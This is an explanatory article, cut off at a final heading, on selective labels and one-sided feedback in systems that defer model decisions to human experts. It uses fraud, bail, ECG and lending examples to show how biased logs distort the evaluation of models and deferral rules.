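# Selective labels and one-sided feedback when models defer to human experts

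## What does a deferral system see, and what does it never see?

A deferral system divides a stream of decisions between a machine-learning model and a human expert. The model produces an answer for each case, which might be a photograph of a skin lesion, a card payment or a customer's question. A deferral rule, or router, determines whether that answer stands or the expert decides. An autonomous case is one the model decides without human review, and a deferred case is one the rule sends to the expert. People discussing human oversight usually call deferred cases escalated cases.

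*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes content moderation on large online platforms, where an algorithm filters out what is easy to detect and a team of moderators screens the rest. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes fraud detection at online merchants, where models process most of the thousands of daily purchases and analysts review the small fraction, perhaps 5%, that are hardest for the model. Expert time is scarce, and models and people tend to fail on different cases, so a good division of labour can outperform either alone.

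In many of these settings, however, nobody checks a decision unless the expert looks at the case. Otherwise, the payment clears or the customer leaves, and no one records whether the model was right. The deferral rule therefore determines which cases can be used to evaluate the model and the rule itself. How serious this is depends on what feedback follows each kind of decision, and researchers have made quite different assumptions about that.

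### The learning-to-defer loss

Letting a classifier decline to answer is an old idea. Chow studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in papers of 1957 and 1970, and the standard later approach, rejection learning, charges the classifier a fixed price for each case that it declines. A fixed price takes no account of whoever has to decide the case afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, put that person into the objective and named the result learning to defer. The learner minimises the total cost over a set of cases, where the cost of case $i$ is

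$$C_i=\begin{cases}\ell(y_i,\hat y_i) & \text{if the model answers}\\ \ell(y_i,m_i)+\gamma & \text{if the model defers}\end{cases}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label, $\hat y_i$ is the model's answer, $m_i$ is the human expert's answer, $\ell$ measures error, and $\gamma$ is a penalty for each deferral. The loss on a case is the model's error if the model decides, or the expert's error plus $\gamma$ if it defers.

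If the expert's error were the same on every case, it would act as part of the fee, and the formula would reduce to ordinary rejection learning, as Madras and colleagues prove. The two methods differ when the expert is better at some cases than at others. Suppose a model for detecting melanoma does badly on the non-pigmented kind, but the doctor who receives the deferred cases does even worse. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send these cases to the doctor, while the learning-to-defer rule would leave them with the model.

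Mozannar and Sontag extended the formulation to any number of classes and split the learner into a classifier $h$ and a rejector $r$, which is the deferral rule. If the loss simply counts mistakes, it reads

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{h(x)\neq y\}\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=0\}+\big(\mathbf{1}\{m\neq y\}+c(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x)=1\}\Big]$$

where $x$ stands for the recorded features of the case, $m$ for the expert's answer and $c(x)$ for an optional fee. Without a fee, the best possible rule defers whenever the expert's chance of being right, given $x$, is at least as high as the probability of the most likely label. With a fee, the expert's advantage also has to cover $c(x)$.

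### What training requires

On any one case, the loss contains only one of its two branches, and the outcome of that branch is enough to score a rule that is already in place. Choosing a rule also requires the loss that the other branch would have produced. The learner therefore needs the true label $y$ and the expert's answer $m$ on every case, whichever way the finished rule will send it. Mozannar and Sontag accordingly assume a training sample of triples $(x_i, y_i, m_i)$.

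Their training objective makes the dependence visible. It treats "defer" as one more class beside the ordinary labels, spreads probabilities $p$ over the enlarged set, and charges each case

$$-\log p_y(x)-\mathbf{1}\{m=y\}\,\log p_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

The first term trains the system to predict the right label. The second trains it to defer, but only on cases where the expert was right. Computing either term requires $y$, and computing the second also requires $m$.

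Researchers can assemble complete triples. Mozannar and Sontag built some of their experts from CIFAR10H, a collection of human labels for a standard set of small images. Madras and colleagues used "semi-synthetic" data with simulated decision-makers because, they said, real decisions are difficult to obtain and evaluate. But a working deferral system does not produce complete triples as a by-product. Leitão and colleagues observe that a fraud team with the capacity to handle only the hardest purchases cannot also review everything that a training set needs. Some methods for several experts require an answer from each expert on every case, and if all $n$ analysts on a team reviewed every deferred purchase, the team's capacity would fall by a factor of $n$.

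Two proposals reduce the need for expert answers. Madras and colleagues suggest sampling decisions from many people, possibly through crowdsourcing, arguing that human decision-makers share common tendencies. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, design active-learning schemes, in which the learner selects the cases to send to an expert. Both still require true labels, which may be harder to obtain than expert answers in a live system.

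### What comes back after each decision

A system that learns while it runs decides a case, receives whatever feedback the setting provides, and moves on to the next, so it has no finished training set. The table lists five patterns of feedback. In the table, "deferral" includes plain abstention, where the learner declines to answer and incurs a penalty, whether or not an expert is present.

| Pattern | After an autonomous answer | After a deferral | A real setting |
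|---|---|---|---|
| Full feedback | The true label | The true label | Weather forecasting, where the weather arrives whoever made the forecast |
| Selected-action (bandit) feedback | Whether the model's answer was right | Whether the expert's answer was right, and what it cost | Question answering, where the user rates the reply |
| Deferral-only feedback | Nothing | The true label | Customer support, where a human agent answers the queries that the system passes on |
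| Reverse pattern | The true label | Nothing beyond the known fee | A voice assistant that asks the user to rephrase |
| Apple tasting | The true label after one of two predictions, nothing after the other | No such action in the original problem | A spam filter, whose user sees the inbox and seldom the spam folder |

A learner sees the most under full feedback. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) assumes this setting, in which the learner observes the outcome at the end of each round even after abstaining. When the system defers to a real expert, though, the true label may not show how well that expert would have done on a case they never saw. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines full information as knowledge of the loss of every available action. In its weather setting, the temperature becomes known each day, so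 the internal model's error can always be calculated, even on days when the system bought an outside forecast. The error of a forecaster whom nobody consulted generally cannot. The setting also assumes that buying a forecast does not change the weather, whereas many human decisions do change what happens next, as in the fraud example below.

Researchers on bandit problems study selected-action feedback, in which a gambler learns the payout only of the machine just played. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for deferral. If the system predicts a label, it learns only whether that label was correct. If it defers to an expert, it learns whether the expert was correct and what the consultation cost. When a predicted label is wrong, the system can infer the correct one if there are only two possible labels, but if there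 are fifty, forty-nine remain possible. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) uses a similar protocol for language models that may reply "I don't know", in which the learner receives a score for the reply it gave and never sees the true answer.

Under deferral-only feedback, the system does not get even that score for the cases it handles itself. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) describes a battery-powered device, such as a smart speaker, that classifies easy requests itself and sends hard ones to an accurate model on a server. Reliable labels come only from the server, so the device cannot find out whether its own answers were right. The "expert" here is a larger machine, but the same pattern holds in the paper's other examples, which include human review of security alerts. In *Minimizing Human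 Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2025), a customer-support system starts with no stored answers and adds a labelled example to its memory each time it passes a query to a human expert. When it guesses instead, it adds nothing to its memory and does not observe the reward for that guess.

*Online Learning with Abstentions* (Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues, 2017) studies the reverse pattern, in which the learner sees the label only if it predicts. When a voice assistant replies that it did not understand, it lengthens the conversation and does not learn the right response to the first request. Because predicting reveals labels, such a system has a reason to answer more often than its current accuracy would justify, whereas a system that sees labels only when it defers has a reason to defer more often.

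Gangrade and colleagues consider both models reasonable and attribute the difference to what abstention means in each. They see it as a final message to the user in Cortes and colleagues' model and as a call for further processing in their own. The distinction can be thin, since both papers use the example of a doctor who orders more tests instead of making a diagnosis, but they assume opposite feedback patterns for it. Which pattern is correct for a given hospital depends on whether the test results are added to the data from which the system learns.

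Apple tasting is older than any of these deferral models. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work by Helmbold and colleagues published in 2000. The learner predicts 0 or 1 and sees the true label only after predicting 1, much as one finds out about an apple only by biting into it. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) uses the example of a spam filter. Users can flag spam that reaches the inbox, but they usually don't read blocked mail, so they don't notice when the filter blocks a message by mistake. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies a learner that can also choose the order in which it takes the cases, as a team with a backlog could.

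If the expert is always right, deferral-only feedback is a form of apple tasting, in which a learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1. Here, the label 1 means "the model is wrong on this case", and predicting 1 means deferring to the expert. The system therefore finds out whether the model was wrong only on the cases it defers. Standard apple tasting counts all mistakes equally, but in deferral a needless review and an uncaught error are rarely equally harmful.

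### A running example

Suppose a model answers 10,000 cases and gives each answer one of three confidence levels. It is right on 98% of the 6,000 high-confidence cases, 85% of the 3,000 medium-confidence cases and 60% of the 1,000 low-confidence cases. An expert who is always right can review any case at a cost of 1, and an error that reaches the outside world costs 10. Feedback is deferral-only, meaning the system learns the correct answer only for cases it sends to the expert.

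Accepting the model's answer has an expected loss of 10 times the model's error rate, and a review has a loss of 1 whatever the answer. Deferral therefore gives a lower expected loss on any level where the model is wrong more than 10% of the time.

| Confidence level | Cases | Model errors | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the expert decides | Current rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 120 | 1,200 | 6,000 | Model decides |
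| Middle | 3,000 | 450 | 4,500 | 3,000 | Model decides |
| Low | 1,000 | 400 | 4,000 | 1,000 | Expert decides |

The current rule defers only the low level. It handles the high and low levels correctly, but it should also defer the middle level, where accepting the model's answers costs 1,500 more than deferring them. In total the rule costs 6,700, compared with 5,200 for the best available rule.

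Nothing in the system's records identifies the 1,500 cases. The expert reviews 1,000 cases and finds 400 model errors. The other 570 errors, 120 at the high level and 450 at the middle level, are missed errors, meaning wrong autonomous decisions that nobody reviewed. Judged on the reviewed cases alone, the model appears to be right 60% of the time, but its accuracy over all 10,000 cases is 90.3%. Knowing the overall error rate on the autonomous cases would not be enough either. The model errs on 570 of those 9,000 cases, or 6.3%, which is below the 10% threshold, so someone who knew only that figure would conclude that the rule was sound. Checking the rule requires the error rate at each level, and the system has no observations at the middle level.

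The example simplifies the model in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), which also assumes an infallible expert and feedback on deferred cases only. The paper's confidence levels can come from self-consistency, where a language model answers the same question several times and the level records how many answers agree. High agreement does not guarantee a correct answer, so the system has to learn the accuracy at each level. The paper also puts deferred queries in a queue, so a label arrives only after an expert reaches the query. Each waiting query adds a cost, and the accuracy below which deferral is worthwhile changes with the length of the queue. Without a queue, the threshold for the costs used here would be fixed at 90%, as in the example.

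### A fallible expert

Madras and colleagues do not assume that the expert is always right. Their decision-maker sees information that the model lacks, such as the results of extra medical tests, but may still be biased or inconsistent. Without that assumption, a deferred case yields only the expert's answer, which may be wrong.

Suppose that the expert in the example is wrong on 5% of cases at every level, that each case is a yes-or-no question, and that the expert's errors are independent of the model's. The model and expert then disagree on 410 of the 1,000 deferred cases. The model is wrong in 380 of these and the expert in the other 30, which would be counted as model errors if the expert's answers were treated as correct. On a further 20 cases both give the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers cannot reveal the error. The total of 410 happens to be close to the model's true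 error count of 400. If the same misleading cases fooled both, so that the model was also wrong on all 50 cases the expert got wrong, the log would contain only 350 disagreements.

Even a small reviewer error rate can change which cases the rule should defer. A deferral now costs 1.5, which is the review fee of 1 plus a 5% chance of an error that costs 10. It saves money only where the model is wrong more than 15% of the time. The model's error rate at the middle level is 15%, so deferring those cases would save nothing, though a team that assumed its reviewers were always right would expect to save 1,500.

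Detecting this requires a source of truth other than the expert. In Dang and colleagues' protocol, the system learns after each deferral whether the expert was correct, but some settings have no such source. Leitão and colleagues point out that a merchant can discover that a purchase was fraudulent only if nobody declined it. When an analyst declines a purchase, the analyst's opinion is recorded, but nobody learns whether the purchase was fraudulent. In such cases the system receives only a judgement after a deferral, so the second-to-last column of the feedback table overstates what the system learns.

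### The answer that nobody gave

The system can also record different things about the model and the expert. On a deferred case, the model's answer takes very little compute to produce, so the system can store it and later compare it with the expert's decision. The 400 errors in the example come from such a silent log, meaning one that the expert doesn't see. Experts who see the model's answer may lean towards it, and the comparison then means little. Fraud analysts, for example, often see the model's score alongside other information. Joint training causes another difficulty, because a classifier that learns together with its deferral rule can specialise in the cases it will keep. Leitão and colleagues regard such a classifier as useless on the cases likely to be deferred. Its logged answers on those cases would be weak evidence of how a general-purpose model would have done.

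The expert never sees an autonomous case, so there is no expert answer to log. The only ways to get one are to ask the expert now or to guess. Mozannar and Sontag suggest guessing with a model of the expert's behaviour, fitted on the cases that have expert answers and used to fill in the others. Leitão and colleagues object that this fails when the two groups of cases differ in kind. Under a working deferral rule they will differ, since analysts review the purchases about which the model is least confident. The guess requires what statisticians call ignorability, which means that, given the recorded features, whether a case reached the expert is unrelated to what the expert would say about it. In the running example, everything on file about the reviewer comes from the 1,000 lowest-confidence cases, but the decision that matters concerns the 3,000 at the middle level.

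Leitão and colleagues conclude that an organisation that already defers by model confidence cannot upgrade by training a learning-to-defer system on its own logs. If it trains one on specially collected data and the pattern of fraud then changes, it cannot use the same method to retrain the system on the new logs, because the cases the model decided alone again lack a human answer and differ from the deferred ones.

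## What is the selective labels problem?

Bail records have the same kind of gap as the records of a deferral system. A court finds out whether a defendant would come back for a hearing only if the judge releases them before trial. Anyone who wants to predict failures to appear, or to check a tool that predicts them, therefore has outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released. Researchers call these outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision determined which cases have them, so those cases are not a random sample.

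*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) brought the problem into machine learning under that name. A new model is meant to improve on human decisions, but those decisions determine which outcomes are available for testing it. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty for newer AI systems. When the stakes are so high that people trust only humans to decide, the data for evaluating a replacement come from the human system it would replace.

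Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) describe the problem with three variables in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. $X$ is the recorded information about a case, $D$ is 1 if an earlier decision selected the case and 0 if not, and $Y^*$ is the outcome that would follow selection. The data record the outcome only as the product $Y = D \times Y^*$. Suppose selection means releasing a defendant before trial, and $Y^*$ is 1 if the defendant would then miss court. $Y$ is 0 for every detained defendant, whatever $Y^*$ would have been, so a zero can mean either that the defendant was released and came to court or that the defendant was detained. An analyst who overlooks the difference counts every detained defendant as having come to court.

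$D$ can depend on more than one person's decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may set a bail amount, which the defendant then pays or doesn't. A lender sees whether an applicant defaults only if it approved the loan and the applicant accepted the terms.

### How large is the bias?

Suppose that a share $s$ of all cases was selected. Let $\mu_1$ be the mean outcome among the selected cases, $\mu_0$ the mean among the others, and $\mu$ the mean over everyone. Then

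$$\mu = s\,\mu_1 + (1-s)\,\mu_0$$

and subtracting this from $\mu_1$ gives

$$\mu_1-\mu=(1-s)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

The bias is the share of cases left out multiplied by the difference in failure rates between the included and omitted cases. Suppose judges detain 40% of defendants, 10% of those released fail to appear, and 30% of those detained would have failed to appear if released. The bias is 0.4 × (10 − 30), or −8 percentage points, so the recorded failure rate is 10% when the true rate is 18%. Treating the detained defendants as successes lowers the estimate further, to 6%.

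The number of cases does not appear in the formula, so a court with a million records has the same bias as a court with a thousand. The bias is larger when judges are good at spotting risk, because their decisions make the two groups differ more. A judge who decided by tossing a coin would produce two similar groups and no bias. The court cannot calculate the bias from its own records because it never observes $\mu_0$. With 40% of the cases missing, any true rate from 6% to 46% fits the same data.

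The same formula applies to the running example of the deferral system, where the selected cases are the 1,000 that the expert reviewed and the outcome is whether the model was wrong. The model erred on 40% of the reviewed cases and 6.3% of the other 9,000, so the bias is 0.9 × 33.7, or about 30 points. This is the difference between 40% and the true error rate of 9.7%. The bias has the opposite sign from the one in the bail example because the router picks cases on which the model does badly, while judges release people they expect to do well.

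### Earlier versions in medicine and credit

Medical statisticians knew about this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. A definitive test such as a biopsy is often expensive or unpleasant, so doctors order it mainly for patients whose cheaper test came back positive. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) showed that this selective testing distorts estimates of the cheaper test's accuracy. The distortion is usually called verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) treats it as the close relative of selective labels in diagnostic medicine.

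Selective labels can strongly distort estimates of a test's accuracy. Suppose a clinic examines 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease. A cheap test detects 80 of the 100 and gives a false alarm for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors order a biopsy for everyone who tests positive and for one in ten of those who test negative. The biopsies find the disease in 80 patients who tested positive and in about 2 who tested negative. Among the biopsied patients, the test caught 80 of 82 sick people, or 98%, although its true detection rate is 80%. The biopsied patients also include 171 healthy people, of whom 81 tested negative, so the test appears to clear only 47% of healthy people when it actually clears 90%.

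The Begg and Greenes correction uses the biopsied patients with each test result to estimate how many of all the patients with that result have the disease. Of the 83 biopsied patients with a negative result, 2 had the disease. Applying that fraction to all 830 patients with negative results gives 20 missed cases, and the estimated detection rate returns to 80%. This works only because the doctors biopsied some of the patients with negative results and had no further reason to suspect the ones they chose. The fraction would be impossible to calculate if they had biopsied none of these patients, and too high if they had chosen the ones who looked ill.

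Banks have the same difficulty with rejected applicants, since a person who never received a loan cannot default on it. Credit analysts use the term "reject inference" for estimating how these applicants would have repaid. According to research reviewed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a bank that skips this step and tests its scoring model only on approved applicants gets a distorted view of the model's accuracy and fairness for everyone who applies.

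### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which compares a model with human judges without guessing how detained defendants would have behaved if released. It relies on some judges releasing more people than others, and on the court assigning cases to judges at random.

Suppose a court assigns 100 cases each to a lenient judge and a strict one. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, 18 of whom fail to appear. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 fail to appear. To estimate how a model would have done at the strict judge's release rate, an evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, all of whom have recorded outcomes, and sorts them by the model's risk score. The evaluator then removes the 20 with the highest scores, as if the model had detained them, leaving 70. If 12 of those 20 had failed to appear, 6 failures remain. The model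 would therefore have 6 failures per 100 cases assigned, compared with 10 for the strict judge.

In general, if the lenient judge received $N$ cases and released $R$ of them, and the stricter judge releases a share $r$, the evaluator removes the $R - rN$ riskiest people from those released. The failure rate is the number of remaining failures divided by $N$. Detaining more people can only lower this rate, because a person in jail cannot miss a hearing, so the comparison is fair only when the release rates match.

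The evaluator only moves people from release to detention. The record already shows what each of them did when released, and a detained person adds no failures. Moving someone from detention to release would require an outcome that nobody observed. Because the evaluator never does this, the method still works when judges notice things that aren't in the data, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom.

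Random assignment makes the lenient judge's 100 defendants comparable with the strict judge's. If the lenient judge heard shoplifting cases and the strict one heard robberies, the difference in charges alone might explain the gap between 6 and 10 failures. Economists call the assignment an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes who gets selected but has no other connection with the outcome. Even with random assignment, 100 cases per judge is far too few, because chance alone would often produce a difference of about 4 failures.

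Contraction also has limits that more data would not remove. It cannot evaluate a release rate above that of the most lenient judge, which is 90% here. The 10 people whom that judge detained stay detained, though the model might have released some of them. The result therefore measures the lenient judge followed by the model. It approximates the model's performance alone only if that judge detains very few people or mostly agrees with the model about whom to detain.

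A deferral system with a single fixed router has no equivalent of a lenient judge to start from. It would need to send a random share of its traffic through a second router that defers more cases, so that an evaluator could trim the larger set of reviewed cases to the size of the smaller one.

### New York's bail decisions

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied these ideas to bail cases heard in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained an algorithm on the released defendants to predict who would fail to appear in court. The algorithm was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. It used only information that the judge had at the hearing.

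Their policy simulation ranked all defendants by predicted risk and detained the riskiest. This would reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% with the same number of failures to appear.

These two figures rely on estimated outcomes as well as contraction, because ranking everyone afresh means releasing some people whom the judges had detained, and those people have no outcomes. The paper fills the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who had similar predicted risk. That assumes judges saw nothing important about the detained defendants beyond what was in the file, so the paper also tests how the gains would change if those defendants were riskier than their files suggested. Contraction, which uses the near-random assignment of New York cases to judges, supports a narrower claim. It suggests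 that when a court wants to detain a few more people than its lenient judges do, the algorithm would choose them better than the stricter judges do.

Another objection is that judges may have goals beyond the outcome being measured. A judge may detain someone to protect a witness, which would count as a mistake in a study that measures only missed hearings. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) raise the same concern about child-maltreatment hotline workers, who consider more kinds of harm than the one outcome in the data. They call this omitted payoff bias. Kleinberg and colleagues report that every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, also fell in their simulation. This weakens the objection but does not remove it.

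Later work on the same city is consistent with this finding. Courthouse News, in *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, reports Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. That figure is a share of judges, so it cannot confirm how much an algorithm would save.

Lakkaraju et al. and Kleinberg et al. both rely on cases where judges disagree. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, there is no record of how such defendants behave when released, so contraction cannot be used to evaluate a model on them.

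### Ignorability and positivity

The bias formula also holds inside any group of cases that look alike on record. For cases with recorded features $x$, it reads

$$\mu_1(x)-\mu(x)=\big(1-s(x)\big)\big(\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)\big)$$

where $s(x)$ is the share of such cases that the earlier decision selected. An analyst who wants to estimate $\mu(x)$ from the selected cases needs two things to be true.

Ignorability here applies to outcomes instead of an expert's answers. It means that among defendants with the same file, those whom judges released and those they detained would fail to appear in court at the same rate if released. If this holds, the last factor in the formula is zero, and so is the bias.

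Positivity, also called overlap, means that every kind of case has some chance of selection, so $s(x)$ is above zero for every $x$. Rambachan and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that $s(x)$ never drops below some fixed positive minimum. If $s(x)$ is zero, cases of that kind have no observed outcomes, and $\mu_1(x)$ is undefined.

When both conditions hold, analysts can correct for the selection. A common method is inverse probability weighting, which weights each observed case by one divided by its chance of selection. If a court releases one in ten defendants of a certain kind, each released defendant counts as ten, standing in for the nine who stayed in jail. The method gives the wrong answer if the jailed defendants differ from the released ones, and it cannot be used if the court released nobody of that kind. Whether either problem arises depends largely on who or what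 selected the cases.

### When people choose the cases

People usually know things about a case that the record leaves out. For example, a doctor sees that a patient is pale and sweating, orders a test, and finds a heart attack. If the data don't record the patient's appearance, it is an unobserved confounder, which is something missing from the data that affects both the decision and the outcome. Ignorability then fails, even if the doctor tests some patients of every recorded kind.

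Schubert and colleagues found a case of this in the diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a group of emergencies in which the blood supply to the heart suddenly drops. An electrocardiogram (ECG) shows some forms clearly but can look normal in others. Doctors can confirm the diagnosis only by catheterisation, guiding a thin tube into the heart's arteries to examine them. In the emergency-department records of an American academic hospital, patients had catheterisation in 2,437 visits, and neither catheterisation nor a stress test in another 65,854.

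The researchers trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, a stand-in for the diagnosis. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Among catheterised patients, the three models scored between 0.740 and 0.770.

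The untested patients had no coronary diagnosis to check the models' predictions against, so Schubert and colleagues looked at who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. On that measure the models scored between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing. Patients the models rated as safer tended to have more events.

The explanation begins with patients whose ECG looks normal. Doctors seldom catheterise them unless something else is alarming, such as chest pain or a blood test. Imagine that 5% of all patients have a form of the disease that leaves no trace on the ECG. Among those with a normal ECG, doctors catheterise 60% of the patients who have this hidden disease, because of their symptoms, and 5% of the patients who don't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease among the tested patients are

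$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\frac{0.60}{0.05}\approx 0.63$$

which is a probability of about 39%. Among the untested patients with a normal ECG, the same calculation gives about 2%. Now take patients with an alarming ECG, and suppose doctors catheterise 95% of those with hidden disease and 90% of those without. Selection hardly changes anything for them, and about 5% of the tested ones have hidden disease.

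Suppose also that ECG-visible disease affects 5% of patients with a normal trace and 35% of those with an alarming one. A tested patient's chance of having either kind of disease is then roughly 44% if the ECG is normal and 40% if it is alarming. A model trained on tested patients would learn that a normal ECG is the worse sign, which is correct for that group but badly wrong for everyone else.

If this mechanism causes the failure, the failure should depend on which form of the disease a model learns to predict. Schubert and colleagues tested this with 17,958 ECGs from patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had undergone angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They trained a separate model for each diagnosis and ran the models on the American hospital's untested patients.

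| Diagnosis that the model learned | AUROC for cardiac events among untested patients |
|---|---|
| Heart attack from a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with a characteristic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.680 |
| All acute coronary syndromes together | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina, which can leave the ECG unchanged | 0.310 |

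When the researchers sorted untested patients into ten groups by the unstable-angina score, 34.3% of the lowest-scoring group had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the highest-scoring group. With the blocked-artery score, the rate rose with the score, as it should, from 2.7% in the lowest group to 30.5% in the highest.

They also ran a simulation in which they knew exactly how patients were selected for testing. A model trained on tested patients reached an AUROC of 0.378 among the untested. Weighting the patients by their chance of being tested, as estimated from the model's input, did not change this. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on a clinical sign that the model never saw, raised the AUROC to 0.638. The weights helped only when they accounted for this unobserved confounder, which an analyst in a real hospital would not have data on.

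The hospital evidence is less clear than the simulation. A cardiac event within 30 days is an imperfect sign of a missed diagnosis, since such events have other causes and many missed cases never lead to one. The model for heart attacks without the characteristic ECG pattern did well, though these too can occur with a normal ECG. The unstable-angina model also did worse than chance at ranking catheterised patients by their risk of cardiac events (AUROC 0.402), so some of its failure must have a cause other than the move from tested to untested patients. The reversal in the models trained at the American hospital itself is harder to dismiss because it appeared in all three, though there too the outcome differed between tested and untested patients.

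### When a fixed rule chooses the cases

A router with a fixed confidence threshold selects cases using only their recorded confidence. Within a confidence level, selection therefore doesn't depend on the outcome, and ignorability holds. In the running example, the expert's 1,000 reviews give an accurate error rate of 40% for the low-confidence level. Positivity fails, though, because the router never selects a high- or middle-confidence case. Weighting doesn't help, because it would mean dividing by those cases' selection probability, which is zero.

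Laws can also create groups of cases with no observed outcomes. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge may release such people, there are no outcomes from which to estimate their risk of failing to appear, however detailed their files are. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who give this example, add that experts can create such groups without a written rule, by all agreeing on the easy cases. They propose using the experts' shared decision as the label for those cases, which is reasonable only if the experts agree because they are right.

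A model will still produce a prediction for a region without labels. It extrapolates from the cases it has seen, and the result depends on the form of the model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct an example in which this goes as wrong as it can. In lending terms, applicants come in two types, every one of them would repay, and nine out of ten are of type −1. The lender's model has a single adjustable number $\theta$, which can range from 0 to some maximum $B$, and it estimates the chance of repayment as

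$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta x}}$$

where $x$ is the applicant's type, −1 or 1. The lender approves anyone with an estimate of at least one half.

If the lender saw outcomes for all applicants, the best choice would be $\theta = 0$, which gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. That is a poor estimate, but this model cannot raise it for one type without lowering it for the other. If $\theta$ is above zero, the lender approves only type 1 applicants and sees only their repayments. Retraining on those data pushes $\theta$ up to its maximum, $B$. If $B$ is 5, the model then gives type −1 applicants a less than 1% chance of repaying, even though all of them would have repaid. This happens without an unobserved confounder or any change in applicants' behaviour. A less restricted model might have extrapolated correctly, but the lender could not tell from the approved loans which model to trust.

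In a presentation on decisions to accept or reject cases, such as loan applications, IBM Research (2021) said the most common approach is to apply a threshold to a model's predictions and then update the model only on the accepted cases.

Ignorability under a fixed rule also requires the log to contain everything the rule used. Suppose a fraud team's router uses a confidence score to decide which purchases to review, but the team stores only the purchase amount and the country. Reviewed and unreviewed purchases of the same amount from the same country will then differ in their scores, and the missing score acts as an unobserved confounder.

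### When both do

In many working systems, a router sends some cases to the expert, and staff may also pull out others that look odd. Suppose that in the running example, staff tend to notice confident answers that are plainly strange. They pull 200 of the 6,000 high-confidence cases and none of the 3,000 middle-confidence ones. The model is wrong on 40 of the 200.

The log now shows an error rate of 20% at the high-confidence level, where the true rate is 2%. Deferral is worthwhile when the error rate is above 10%, so a team that trusted the log would send all 6,000 cases to the expert. This would cost 6,000, compared with 1,200 if the model decided. Ignorability has failed at this level because the staff chose cases by signs of error that nobody recorded. Positivity has failed at the middle level, where deferral would save 1,500, and the log still has no data for that level. To correct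 the high-confidence figure, the team would have to know what made those 200 cases look odd. To estimate the error rate at the middle level, it would first have to review some of those cases.

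## Why can a deferral rule fail to correct its own mistakes?

Suppose the team in the running example starts sending middle-level cases to the expert. The team should keep deferring these cases, because the model is right on 85% of them and deferral is worthwhile when the model is right less than 90% of the time. But the team doesn't know this accuracy and has to estimate it from the reviews. A natural rule is to review 10 cases, calculate the share the model got right, and keep deferring only while that share is below 90%.

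The chance that the model is right on at least 9 of the 10 is

$$10\times 0.85^{9}\times 0.15+0.85^{10}\approx 0.347+0.197=0.544$$

so this rule is more likely than not to stop deferring. The model then decides every middle-level case alone, no more labels arrive, and the estimate stays at 90% or 100% for good. Each of those cases costs 1.5 on average instead of 1. Over 3,000 cases the loss comes to almost 1,500, and it grows for as long as the system runs.

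The opposite mistake, deferring too often, corrects itself because every deferral brings a label. At the high confidence level the model is right 98% of the time, but by chance it could get only 8 of the first 10 reviewed cases right. The rule would then keep deferring high-confidence cases, with a loss of 1 each, compared with an average loss of 0.2 if the model decided. If the model is right on the next 10 cases, which happens 82% of the time, its record rises to 18 out of 20 and it decides these cases again under the rule. Those 10 extra deferrals add a total of 8 to the expected loss.

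Reviewing more cases before deciding makes the lasting mistake less likely. After 100 reviews, a model with 85% accuracy has about a 10% chance of having at least 90 right. Checking more often makes the mistake more likely. If the rule first checks after 10 reviews and then after every further review, the chance that it eventually stops deferring the middle level rises from 54% to about 67%. This happens because a run of correct answers at any point ends the reviews, while a run of wrong ones only leads to more reviews. If the rule checks from the first review, it stops after a single case 85% of the time.

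### What makes the error permanent

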